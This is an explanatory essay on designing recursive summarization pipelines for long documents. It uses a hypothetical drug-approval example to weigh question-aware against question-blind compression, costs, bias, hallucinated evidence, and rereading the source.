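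Enlarging the compressor helped much more than enlarging the predictor. On questions about long, synthetic clinical records, a Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters led to 1.6 times as many correct answers as one with 1.5 billion. Its summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.5 times as much information per token. Increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by no more than 12% on the clinical records and 1% on financial filings. With compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the clinical records was up to four percentage points higher than when GPT-4o read the records itself.

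The larger compressor needed only 1.3% more computation to write its summaries, because they were much shorter. This estimate is based on the number of tokens the model writes. A larger model also needs more computation to read each chunk, and reading may account for most of the computation in a pipeline whose leaves read far more than they write.

He and his colleagues then applied their findings to a system that writes research reports, in which the predictor divides the task into parts and the compressors summarize web pages for each part. With GPT-4o as the predictor and a 14-billion-parameter compressor, the reports scored 2.3% higher than when GPT-4o read the uncompressed pages, and the GPT-4o fees were 28.1% of what they were without compression. The compressors could run on the user's own computer, so the fees don't include the cost of running the compressors.

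These results support using more compute at the leaves, at least when they are small to begin with. The compressor's errors also suggest why a better root helps so little, since a more capable predictor can't restore what the summary lacks. In 36.3% of these errors the summary contained a wrong answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 30.4% it left out some of the details needed. However, the models were mostly from 2024 and didn't reason at length before answering, so the balance between leaves and root may be different for newer ones.

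Mutual information is a less reliable guide to what a summary should contain. It had a correlation of −0.84 with a model's error in predicting text from web pages, and summaries with more information per token generally led to more correct answers. But it measures information about the document, whether or not it helps answer the question. A leaf that returned only a trial's registration number could get the maximum score, because the number identifies the document exactly, but the regulator would learn nothing about the drug's safety.

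### The same task with and without the question

The compressors in that study always had the question, so the study doesn't show how much the question helped. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the instruction given to its compressor, CoMem. CoMem reduces a text to a small number of vectors, in this test one for every 32 tokens. It received either the real question or a general instruction to preserve all potentially useful information. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

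| Set of questions | With the question | With a general instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.9% | 37.9% |
| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 46.1% |
| MuSiQue | 29.7% | 21.0% |
| Natural Questions | 70.1% | 56.0% |

The question made a difference of 9 to 18 percentage points, partly because of how the researchers trained CoMem. They gave it the same text with eight different questions and rewarded it for producing a different summary each time, so it had little practice at summarizing without a real question.

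CoMem's lead is smaller over a compressor designed to work without the question. In another test by the same researchers, with Mistral-7B giving the answers, one such compressor, PISCO, scored 2.8, 5.1 and 6.6 points below CoMem on three of the sets and slightly above it on MuSiQue. PISCO also did much better than RAM on all four sets, although RAM sees the question.

RAM did far better in its developers' own tests. Tang and colleagues compared seven compressors by having Llama-3.1-8B answer questions and summarize news from texts shortened to a quarter of their length.

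| Compressor | Sees the question? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAM | Yes | 47.0 |
| Activation Beacon | No | 43.5 |
| Provence | Yes | 42.6 |
| EXIT | Yes | 42.5 |
| LongLLMLingua | Yes | 38.1 |
| LLMLingua-2 | No | 35.4 |
| ICAE | No | 30.4 |

Activation Beacon did better than three of the four compressors that see the question, two of them only narrowly. Tang and colleagues also report exact-match scores, but on one set of questions RAM's exact-match score is higher than its F1. That is impossible under the usual definitions, since every exact match also gets a perfect F1, so F1 is the safer figure to use.

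Asante and Li removed the question from their own system, TopoCompress. Its average F1 fell from 59.7 to 49.3 with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and from 51.4 to 38.6 with a limit of 500. The question mattered more at the tighter limit, as one would expect, because a longer summary can keep evidence for several possible questions. At 2,000 tokens, LLMLingua-2, which doesn't use the question, scored 51.2, and LongLLMLingua, which does, scored 51.4. At 500 tokens, LongLLMLingua was four points ahead.

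Together, these tests are good evidence that a particular compressor does better with the question than without it, but much weaker evidence that any question-aware compressor will beat any question-blind one. In all three papers, the researchers' own system did best overall, and RAM's results differed greatly between two of them, which shows how much the outcome depends on who runs the comparison. Most of the questions also had short factual answers, which a leaf can recognise more easily than evidence for a verdict.

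### What each question costs

A question-blind pipeline summarizes the source once and can use the result for every later question. A question-aware pipeline has to go back to the source each time. If *C* is the cost of making the blind summaries, *B* the cost of answering one question from them, and *A* the cost of answering one question with question-aware summaries, the two pipelines cost the same when the number of questions is

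*C* ÷ (*A* − *B*)

Suppose a drug file of 200,000 tokens is split into 20 chunks, and a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Question-blind leaves need longer summaries because each summary has to cover many possible questions, so suppose each is 500 tokens. Reading the file costs $0.20 and writing the summaries costs $0.05, so *C* is $0.25. The root then reads 10,000 tokens for each question, so *B* is $0.01 if the answer is very short. Question-aware leaves might write only 100 tokens each. For every question, reading the file costs $0.20, writing the replies costs $0.01, and reading them at the root costs $0.002, so *A* is $0.212. The break-even point is 0.25 ÷ 0.202, or about 1.2 questions.

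| Number of questions | Question-blind | Question-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.26 | $0.21 |
| 2 | $0.27 | $0.42 |
| 10 | $0.35 | $2.12 |
| 100 | $1.25 | $21.20 |

For a single decision, passing the question down is cheaper and likely to be more accurate. From the second question on, it costs more, and the developer has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth it. With 100 questions, the question-aware pipeline costs about $20 more. If it answered 14 more of them correctly, as CoMem did on Natural Questions, each additional correct answer would cost about $1.40. That is trivial for a drug approval but might be too much for a free search engine that answers millions of questions a day.

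The break-even point moves if the leaves don't have to reprocess the whole source for each question. Some services charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If that text cost a tenth as much, the question-aware pipeline would cost $0.212 for the first question and $0.032 for each later one, and would remain cheaper for up to three questions. The discount requires putting the question after the chunk, because the model can reuse its earlier work only up to the first change in the text. CoMem puts the question first, so it would have to reprocess each chunk for every new question.

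A root that issues its own questions can also save money by reading selectively. On the research questions over 1,000 documents, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system cost an average of $0.99 per question. They estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read all the documents once. If answering from ready-made summaries cost $0.05 per question, a blind pipeline would become cheaper by the second or third question about the same documents. Including the cost of writing the summaries would delay that point.

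Some runs can cost far more than the average, though. When the researchers allowed two levels of sub-questions on the task of classifying and counting entries, runs cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. They list runaway costs from sub-questions as an unsolved problem, so anyone using such a system would need to set a spending limit.

Question-blind summaries also save the user time because they can be made before anyone asks a question. At the 32-fold compression used above, CoMem's vectors cut the time to generate an answer from 0.053 to 0.012 seconds, not counting the time to make the vectors. A developer can make them in advance with a general instruction, but if CoMem uses the real question, the user has to wait while it compresses the text. The researchers estimated that this takes about as much computation as reading the full text, so compressing a text for only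 one question would save little.

Many systems therefore separate the work that depends on the question from the work that doesn't. TopoCompress calculates its numerical representation of each passage once and repeats only the scoring and selection for each new question. A regulator could similarly have the leaves record the strength of every known harm signal once, since every later decision about the drug's safety is likely to need it. The leaves would then return to the file only for questions that those records can't answer.

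## What a summarizer that knows the question may miss or distort

Suppose the regulator asks every leaf to list the liver injuries in its chunk. One chunk contains a memo explaining that the patients in the trial took a capsule, whereas the company has applied to sell a tablet that releases the drug much faster. The memo doesn't mention the liver, so a leaf can answer the question correctly and leave the memo out. The regulator could then receive a complete list of liver injuries without learning that the trial tested a different product from the one the company wants to sell.

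Knowing the question can also lead a leaf to settle on an answer early and pick evidence that fits it, or to report evidence that isn't in its chunk. These failures have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Facts the question did not ask for

People often fail to notice something in plain view while they concentrate on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts are immune to it. Twenty-four radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

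Novices did no better on this task. Experts have noticed more than novices in other tasks, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse, so a more capable reader isn't necessarily safer.

The gorilla had no medical significance, but the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers studies in which the unexpected item was medically important, such as a large breast mass. It cites evidence that noticing one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. If leaves behave similarly, one that has just found a liver injury might be more likely to miss a heart problem on the same page.

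The comparison with language models is limited because a model processes every word of its chunk. A leaf can omit the memo simply because it was told to report liver injuries. To find out how often this happens, a tester could adapt the design of *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), in which physicians interpreted four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*. The tester could add the memo to randomly chosen chunks of the drug file and count how many summaries mention it when the summarizer is given the question and when it isn't.

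### Evidence chosen to fit an answer

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American, Brandon Mayfield. Several other examiners confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the case to test how much examiners' conclusions depend on what they expect to find.

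For each of five experienced examiners, the researchers took a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier. A colleague gave each examiner their pair and said, falsely, that it was the one the FBI had got wrong. The examiners had agreed to covert testing but didn't know this was the test. They were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints, but just one still found a match. Three said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

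Five people are a very small sample, and the story was an unusually strong hint. Nobody judged their old prints again without the story, so the experiment also doesn't show how often examiners would have changed their judgments anyway. A later experiment with six examiners used more ordinary hints, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that these examiners changed 4 of the 24 judgments (17%) that they repeated with a hint. But they also changed 2 of the 24 that they repeated without one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

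The evidence for a real effect comes from the wider literature. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. The effect is probably strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. Dror and colleagues note that such problems arise mainly with distorted or incomplete prints.

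A leaf given the question "should the regulator approve this drug?" could go wrong in a similar way. If most of its chunk looks reassuring, it might conclude that the answer is yes and describe one ambiguous case of jaundice as "unrelated to treatment", although the case record leaves the cause open. The root would then receive this interpretation with no sign that the cause is uncertain.

The damage can spread when leaves read in sequence. Suppose the first leaf finds a slight excess of headaches and writes "the drug looks unsafe" in the running notes. The next chunk mentions that several patients felt "unsteady", which may or may not mean dizziness. Because of the note, the second leaf reports an excess of dizziness. The root has two weak signals, enough for rejection, but the second came largely from the headaches, so the root has counted the headaches twice.

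*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes the same double counting in court. If a DNA examiner knows that a witness has identified the suspect, the testimony can influence the DNA result, and the jury then hears both as if they were independent. In 2024 a court in Oregon barred prosecutors from telling a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew them before doing the verification.

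Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking* to control when an examiner learns potentially biasing information. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far the examiner can revise the first analysis afterwards, and that the examiner should document any changes. Otherwise, someone who had seen the suspect's print could go back and "find" matching features in a smudge.

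*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the procedure to other kinds of expert decision. The expert still starts with the evidence itself. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the remaining information should follow in order, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant first. The expert should not receive information that the task doesn't require. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need a suspect's criminal history, for example, but according to Dror examiners receive it in over 40% of cases.

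### Evidence that the chunk does not contain

A question about liver injuries goes to every leaf, including those whose chunks contain nothing about the liver. The closest experiments to this case test models with questions about things their documents don't mention. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models this way and reported each model's lowest rate of invented answers across the settings tested. With documents of 32,000 tokens, 17 models invented answers to more than 25% of these questions, seven stayed below 10%, and the best reached 1.19%. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%.

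Longer inputs made some models much more likely to invent answers, which favours short chunks. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6 was asked about things that didn't exist, and it invented answers to 10.2% of the questions at shorter lengths and 78.6% at longer ones. A model can also invent answers even if it does well on questions that the documents do answer. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 with 128,000 tokens scored 88.3% on those questions but made up answers to 30.4% of the ones about things that didn't exist. A developer who tested leaves only on chunks with relevant evidence would miss these invented answers.

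Even a low rate of false reports matters when many leaves get the same question. Suppose 20 leaves look for the strong signal from earlier, the pattern of liver injuries. Each leaf always reports the pattern if it is there, and sometimes reports it when it isn't. The regulator rejects the drug if any leaf reports the pattern.

| Chance that a leaf invents the signal | Files without the signal that get a false report | Expected value per drug |
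|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 76.5 |
| 1% | 18% | 62.6 |
| 2% | 33% | 51.1 |
| 5% | 64% | 27.4 |
| 10% | 88% | 9.3 |

Approving every drug without reading anything is worth 50, so the pipeline is worse than not reading once the rate of invented evidence exceeds about 2.1%. Only one of the 35 models was below that rate at 32,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, because the leaves would read shorter chunks, the questions were designed as traps, and the tests predate the strongest models of late 2026. The calculation also assumes that leaves invent evidence independently and that nobody checks their reports. If the root could check the exact passage behind each report, it could discard much of the invented evidence.

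A question can also contain a false premise, as "How severe were the liver injuries?" does if there were none. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, and the model made up answers to 69.1% of them. Three other small models did so for roughly 7% to 26%.

The wording of the question matters too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly its questions to models took a claim for granted, from level 0 to level 4. The table shows how accurate the responses were for claims that weren't wholly true.

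| Model | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, no reasoning | 74.7% | 61.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning | 80.0% | 69.5% | 55.2% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped, but their accuracy still fell sharply. A regulator who suspects liver damage and words the question to reflect that may get a summary that repeats the suspicion and appears to support it with evidence.

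### When background information helps

Withholding the question or the background also has drawbacks. Doctors have long argued over whether the person reading a scan should know the patient's symptoms. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed studies comparing the two and found that clinical information improved accuracy overall. They concluded that the usual practice of providing it seemed justified. Later results are less clear. According to Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, some studies found that the information helped radiologists, while others found that it biased them and led to more false positives.

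Some of the apparent benefit of knowing the symptoms when reading a scan may come from how researchers make the comparison. Symptoms help predict a disease without any scan, so a reader who ignored the scan and repeated what the symptoms suggested would still do better than chance. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* proposes a fairer test, in which the final diagnosis always combines the scan reading with the symptoms, and the only difference is whether the person reading the scan knew the symptoms. If blind readings lead to better diagnoses, the doctor should receive the blind reading and the symptoms separately and combine them.

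Forensic examiners have similarly argued for having context. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's reply, which uses a model of how evidence leads to convictions. He argues that irrelevant information can lead an examiner to accept a weaker resemblance as a match, and that even slightly lowering the standard for a match can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

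This suggests that a pipeline should give its leaves only the background they need to recognise evidence. For example, a leaf needs to be told that high levels of certain enzymes in the blood can indicate liver damage. It doesn't need to be told that another country has already rejected the drug. That fact may well be relevant to the verdict, but the root can take it into account once, after the leaves have reported. The leaf also doesn't need the regulator's 10% threshold if it only has to report how strong each sign is.

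### Designs that keep the question but limit the damage

Several changes to a leaf's instructions could preserve most of the benefit of the question.

| Design | Instruction for the drug file | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | "List any changes in patients' liver results, for better or worse." | The leaf omits whatever isn't about the liver. |
| Explicit "nothing found" | "For each sign of harm, answer *present*, *tested for and absent* or *not covered*." | The leaf chooses the wrong answer. |
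| Field for surprises | "Report anything that conflicts with the assumptions listed below." | Nobody listed the assumption that turns out to be false. |
| Blind pass, then informed pass | "Record the findings in this chunk." The question follows later. | The first notes omit a finding, and the second pass doesn't add it. |

Neutral wording has no downside. Dror gives the example of someone asked to identify a person in video footage. The police should ask whether the viewer recognises anyone, not whether the viewer can see a particular suspect. He also recommends considering several explanations for the same evidence. A leaf must do this if it has to estimate how common a finding is with harmful drugs and with safe ones.

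The "nothing found" answer needs separate versions for a missing result and a normal result, because they affect the verdict very differently. Suppose one chunk reports a pattern of liver injuries, which adds 2.08 on the logarithmic scale and justifies rejecting the drug, and another covers a group of patients whose livers nobody tested. If the second chunk's leaf writes "no liver injuries", the root may treat this as a clear test result and subtract 1.50. The total then falls to 0.58, below the 0.75 needed for rejection, and the regulator approves a drug with a 29.6% chance of being harmful. If the leaf had written "not covered", the total would have stayed at 2.08 and the regulator would have rejected the drug.

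Adding a "nothing found" option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it at the right time. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked models directly whether real questions from Reddit were sound. Half of the questions had a false premise. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average of 0.93 and the others 0.84. The researchers also set a cut-off to keep models from answering questions with false premises. For four of the five models, they could certify that the cut-off let through at most 15% of those questions, but it let through only 9% to 25% of the sound ones. A summarizer that strict would discard most of the evidence. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly finds that trying to check premises makes models that are bad at it worse at ordinary questions.

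A field for surprises has a precedent in radiology. A lung nodule is an *incidental finding* if the scan was for pneumonia, but not if it was for suspected cancer. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists usually have to report incidental findings. Their training gives them specific ways to search for problems other than the one in question. But reporting every incidental finding also does harm, since many turn out to need no action and lead to worry and unnecessary care.

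For the leaves, the equivalent of that training is a short list of assumptions the question depends on. In the drug case, the list could include that the trial used the product the company wants to sell, that patients took the recorded doses, and that nobody altered the data. A leaf with this list would have a reason to report the memo about the capsules. The field should also allow an empty answer. If all 20 leaves have to find something surprising, the root will receive at least 19 trivial facts along with the memo.

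The pipeline can adapt sequential unmasking by having each leaf read its chunk twice, first without the question and then with it. In the first pass, the leaf records the findings in its chunk, and a program stores these notes so that nothing can change them. In the second pass, the leaf gets the question, the chunk and its notes. It can add details that the question makes relevant, such as batch numbers, or reinterpret a finding, but it has to list every change and give a reason. The root receives both versions.

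The first pass has to be a separate run of the model, without the question in its instructions. Including the question and telling the leaf to ignore it may not work. Dror and colleagues told five examiners to ignore information they had been given, and four changed their conclusions anyway.

At the earlier prices for the drug file, the blind pass costs $0.25, including 500 tokens of notes per chunk. If the service charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading a chunk, the second pass and the root add about $0.05, so the total is $0.30, compared with $0.21 for the informed pass alone. Without the discount, the total is about $0.48. The blind notes can also be reused as summaries for later questions.

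There seems to be no published test of this order of reading with language models, so the case for it rests on studies of people. A developer could test it by adding ambiguous findings to a file and giving some leaves a question that hints at an answer. If the blind pass works, the hint should affect the strengths that leaves report less than it does with a single informed pass. Both methods should have the same total length for notes, because longer notes alone might reduce the bias.

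## Keeping a way back to the source

A summary can omit all the evidence for a decision and still let someone make it later, if it records where the evidence is. For example, a leaf with no room for the list of batch numbers can still include the line "batch numbers for all patients: chunk 14, page 6". The regulator can't tell from this line who received batch 7, but if that batch turns out to be contaminated, they can check the page, provided somebody has kept the file.

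### What an address is worth

Lin and colleagues show with a small example that an address can be valuable even when it carries no information about the answer. Suppose an archive has four numbered boxes, each equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1. One box, picked at random, holds the answer to a question. Opening a box shows its digit and whether it is the right box. Someone who knows only the right box's number can still only guess the digit, so the number carries zero bits of information about the answer, but it lets them go straight to the right box.

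Without the number, the person has to search. The right box is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth one opened, so finding it takes 2.5 openings on average. If the person has time to open only one box, they miss the right one three times in four and have to guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 3/8.

| Boxes the person may open | Error rate without the number | Error rate with it |
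|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that an address is useless to a reader who can't open anything. If readers only ever asked this one question, storing the answer would take one bit, while storing the box number takes two. Addresses are most useful when many questions are possible. One line giving the location of the batch list helps with a question about any patient, whereas storing every possible answer means storing the whole list.

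An address also makes the earlier choice between two tables easier when a leaf has room for only one. The table of side effects by age had a 60% chance of being useful, and would be worth 5 if it was. The batch numbers had a 2% chance, and would be worth 200. Suppose that an address takes almost no room, that each lookup subtracts 1 from the value, and that 5% of lookups fail.

| Table in the summary | Table left as an address | Expected value |
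|---|---|---|
| Batch numbers | None | 4.00 |
| Batch numbers | Side effects by age | 6.25 |
| Side effects by age | Batch numbers | 6.78 |

The leaf should keep the batch numbers if it can't give addresses, but otherwise it should keep the table people need often and give an address for the batch numbers, because the regulator needs to look them up only when the question arises. This preference would reverse if more than about 58% of lookups failed. In general, Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the resources needed to store an item with those needed to store its address, plus the expected burden of later lookups and failures.

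### Notes and lookups together

Their experiments measure how much it helps a reader to be able to look things up. They used 3,075 questions from three benchmarks about long conversations: 1,986 from LoCoMo, 500 from LongMemEval-S and 589 from PersonaMem. DeepSeek Flash wrote notes of at most 4,096 bytes on each conversation without seeing the questions. A keyword search then used each question to fetch up to 4,096 bytes of the original text. Two models answered from the notes, the fetched text, both, the whole conversation, or nothing. The table gives the models' scores out of 100.

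| Questions | Reader | Nothing | Notes | Fetched text | Both | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | DeepSeek Flash | 16.7 | 39.7 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| LongMemEval-S | DeepSeek Flash | 8.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.8 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek Flash | 45.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
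| PersonaMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 59.3 |

On LongMemEval-S, adding fetched text to the notes raised both readers' scores by about 20 points. On PersonaMem, which tests whether a model can follow a person's changing preferences, it added only 1.5 and 3.9 points, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from length alone, because readers with both sources had up to twice as much text as readers with one. The experiment is good evidence for keeping the original text searchable, but it doesn't test whether addresses in a summary help, because the search used the question and ignored the notes.

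The token savings depended on how many questions shared the same notes. On LoCoMo, with about 200 questions per conversation, DeepSeek Flash processed 2,326 tokens per question, including a share of the tokens used to write the notes, compared with 32,040 for the whole conversation. LongMemEval-S has only one question per conversation, so writing the notes left no net saving.

### Going back to the page

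To use addresses, a pipeline needs a root that can do more than read:

1. Each leaf attaches the location of its chunk to its summary.
2. The root reads the summaries with the question and reaches a provisional verdict.
3. It checks whether the verdict depends on something the summaries leave open.
4. It chooses a passage and rereads the original.
5. It revises the verdict, then either chooses another passage or stops.

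*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ReadAgent, an early system of this kind built at Google DeepMind. A language model divides a text into pages at natural breaks and shortens each page to a "gist" labelled with its page number. To answer a question, the model reads all the gists and selects pages to read in full. These pages replace their gists, and the model answers from the combined text. One version selects all the pages at once, while another selects them one at a time, using what it has just read to choose the next, until it replies "STOP" or reaches a limit.

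The model could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time. On books averaging 71,000 words, ReadAgent's answers were rated 13% higher than those of the best method that only searched for relevant pages. On shorter articles, ReadAgent did better than the same model reading the full text. With up to two lookups per question, it also processed 20.4% fewer words in total, but only because about nine questions shared each article's gists.

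ReadAgent's root must read every gist, so the list eventually becomes too long. *Realize What Matters* (2026) tested the method on much larger collections and had to enlarge the pages from about 600 words to 6,000 to keep the cost practical. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) rebuilt ReadAgent with gists of up to 60 words per page and found that they lost details from lists and tables. Such a gist might still mention a table, but a root looking for one patient's liver result may not be able to tell that the table includes it.

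Newer systems give the root other ways to find a passage. In *General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025), a planning model can reopen up to five pages by number, or search by keyword or similarity of meaning. Its instructions forbid it to guess page numbers. The agent in *DocAtlas* (2026) searches a tree of summaries and attaches what it learns from pages to the parts of the tree that cover them. It also records where it looked and found nothing, so it doesn't need to search there again.

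### Searching a tree of summaries

The layers of a recursive pipeline already form a tree that a root could search. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) builds such trees specifically for searching. It cuts a text into passages of about 100 tokens and groups those with similar meanings, even if they are far apart in the text. A passage can belong to several groups. A language model summarizes each group, and RAPTOR then groups the summaries and has them summarized in turn.

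The researchers compared two ways of searching the tree. The first picks the top-level summaries most similar to the question, then the most similar items beneath those, and so on down to the original passages. The second ranks all the summaries and original passages together. On a sample of 20 documents, the second method did consistently better. Sarthi and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility, since it can retrieve mostly summaries for a broad question and mostly passages for a narrow one.

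Ranking summaries and original passages together has another advantage for rare details, because a passage can be retrieved even if no summary mentions it. A search from the top can reach a passage only if every summary above it keeps some hint of its contents. If each of three layers keeps the hint nine times in ten, the search can find the passage about 73% of the time.

*VistaTree* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that summarizes images of pages. The model gave worse answers when it descended the tree of summaries than when it received all the lowest-level summaries at once. Descending the tree let it start with a shorter outline, but because of the extra steps, it didn't consistently read less.

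*Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) questions whether a tree meant for searching needs written summaries. Its system, NavTree, builds the tree without a language model. On multiple-choice questions about long articles, NavTree beat the researchers' own version of RAPTOR, which used summaries by GPT-4o. The lead was 4.9 percentage points when the answering model could read 1,024 tokens and 1.1 points at 2,000. At 256 tokens, RAPTOR won by 7.5 points, because only one item fitted and a summary of several passages was more useful than a single passage. Good summaries matter less for finding originals if a root has room to read them.

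### When to reread

The rule for rereading follows from the value of information. The root should reread a passage when it expects the decision to improve enough to justify the effort of reading. To judge this, the root needs some idea of what the passage might contain, but it doesn't need to know what the passage actually contains.

In the drug case, suppose the summaries report no signs of harm but list two sets of results that no leaf interpreted: liver tests in chunk 14 and heart tests in chunk 9. As before, each set has an 80% chance of containing a strong signal if the drug is harmful and a 10% chance if it is safe. The chance of harm is 5%, so the provisional verdict is to approve. A specialist has to interpret the originals, at a cost of 12 per passage in the regulator's units.

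The liver tests are worth 26.5, so the regulator pays for them. If they show the pattern of injuries, the chance of harm rises to 29.6% and the verdict changes to reject. The heart tests could still reverse it, because a clear result would lower the chance of harm to 8.6%. Averaged over both possible results, that option is worth

0.633 × 100 − 0.059 × 900 = 10

This is less than 12, so the regulator stops and rejects the drug. If the liver tests are clear instead, the chance of harm falls to 1.2%. Even a strong signal from the heart tests would then raise it only to 8.6%, so reading them has no value and the regulator approves the drug.

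The same passage can thus be worth reading at one point and not at another:

| Chance of harm before rereading | Verdict without rereading | Gain from a passage that may contain a strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approve | 0 |
| 5% | Approve | 26.5 |
| 10% | Either | 63 |
| 29.6% | Reject | 10 |
| 77.1% | Reject | 0 |

Lin and colleagues also calculate whether the source is worth keeping available. Each future lookup counts as its gain minus its cost, or zero if that is negative, and the average must exceed the cost of keeping the source. In the example of the three linked projects, the notes record whether Quince is finished but omit Rue's receipt. Looking up the receipt is worth 3/8 if Quince is finished, because Verbena then depends on it, and 1/8 if not. A lookup costs 1/4, so the agent should look only when Quince is finished. Keeping the receipt available costs another 1/32.

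| Policy | Expected loss plus costs |
|---|---|
| Don't keep the receipt | 8/32 |
| Keep it and always look | 9/32 |
| Keep it and look only if Quince is finished | 7/32 |

The rule can stop too early if it is applied to one passage at a time. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% and ten unread passages might each contain a different weak signal. Each passage is worth 0 alone, so the regulator would never open the first. Reading all ten is worth about 4.3, because four or more signals would justify rejection. Even if each reading subtracts 0.1 from that value, the regulator should read them all. The root has to consider groups of related passages as well as single ones.

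ReadAgent doesn't calculate any of this, and its instructions let the model decide when to stop. Rereading a chunk costs about one cent at the earlier rates, which is rarely a good reason to stop when the decision is as important as approving a drug. The harder problem is that a model relying on the root may badly underestimate what an unread passage could contain.

### Agents that compact their own history

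Agents face this problem whenever they compact a long conversation into a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". It advises developers first to write compaction instructions that capture everything relevant, and then to trim what proves unnecessary. It also describes agents that keep file paths, web links and stored searches instead of the material itself, which they load when they need it.

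*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), published by Anthropic, demonstrates compaction with an agent that read eight invented review articles on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in total. Compaction reduced the conversation to a summary of about 2,800 tokens. A check found all three main facts it searched for in the summary, but none of three figures from appendix tables. The check covered only one summary and searched for short strings such as "18", which could match by accident. After compaction, the agent could still open the articles but didn't reread any of them. It ran two keyword searches and wrote its final answer. The task didn't ask for the appendix figures, so the agent had no reason to look for them.

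The safest material to remove is whatever the agent can get again. Anthropic's service can delete old tool results, such as the contents of a file, while keeping a record that the agent opened the file, so the agent knows where to find it. In a controlled test, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, similarly found that deleting an agent's reasoning after it had written the resulting code to a file did not change its score. When the researchers hid feedback the agent had already received, the agent took an extra step to retrieve it.

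Conversations can be kept in the same way. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account, describes saving the full conversation as a file after each compaction so that the agent can search it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that selects from the complete history at every user request. In its coding sessions, 70% of the changes from one request to the next brought back at least one block of history that the previous selection had left out. Such blocks made up 7% of the selection early on and 18% from the ninth request onward. The system's choices may differ from what the agent needed, but they suggest that relevance shifts too much to rely on a single early selection.

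Returning to the source uses tokens. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) examined nine coding sessions and found that 24 of 61 rereads were of material the agent had first read before a compaction. In the worst session, rereading such material took about 31,600 tokens.

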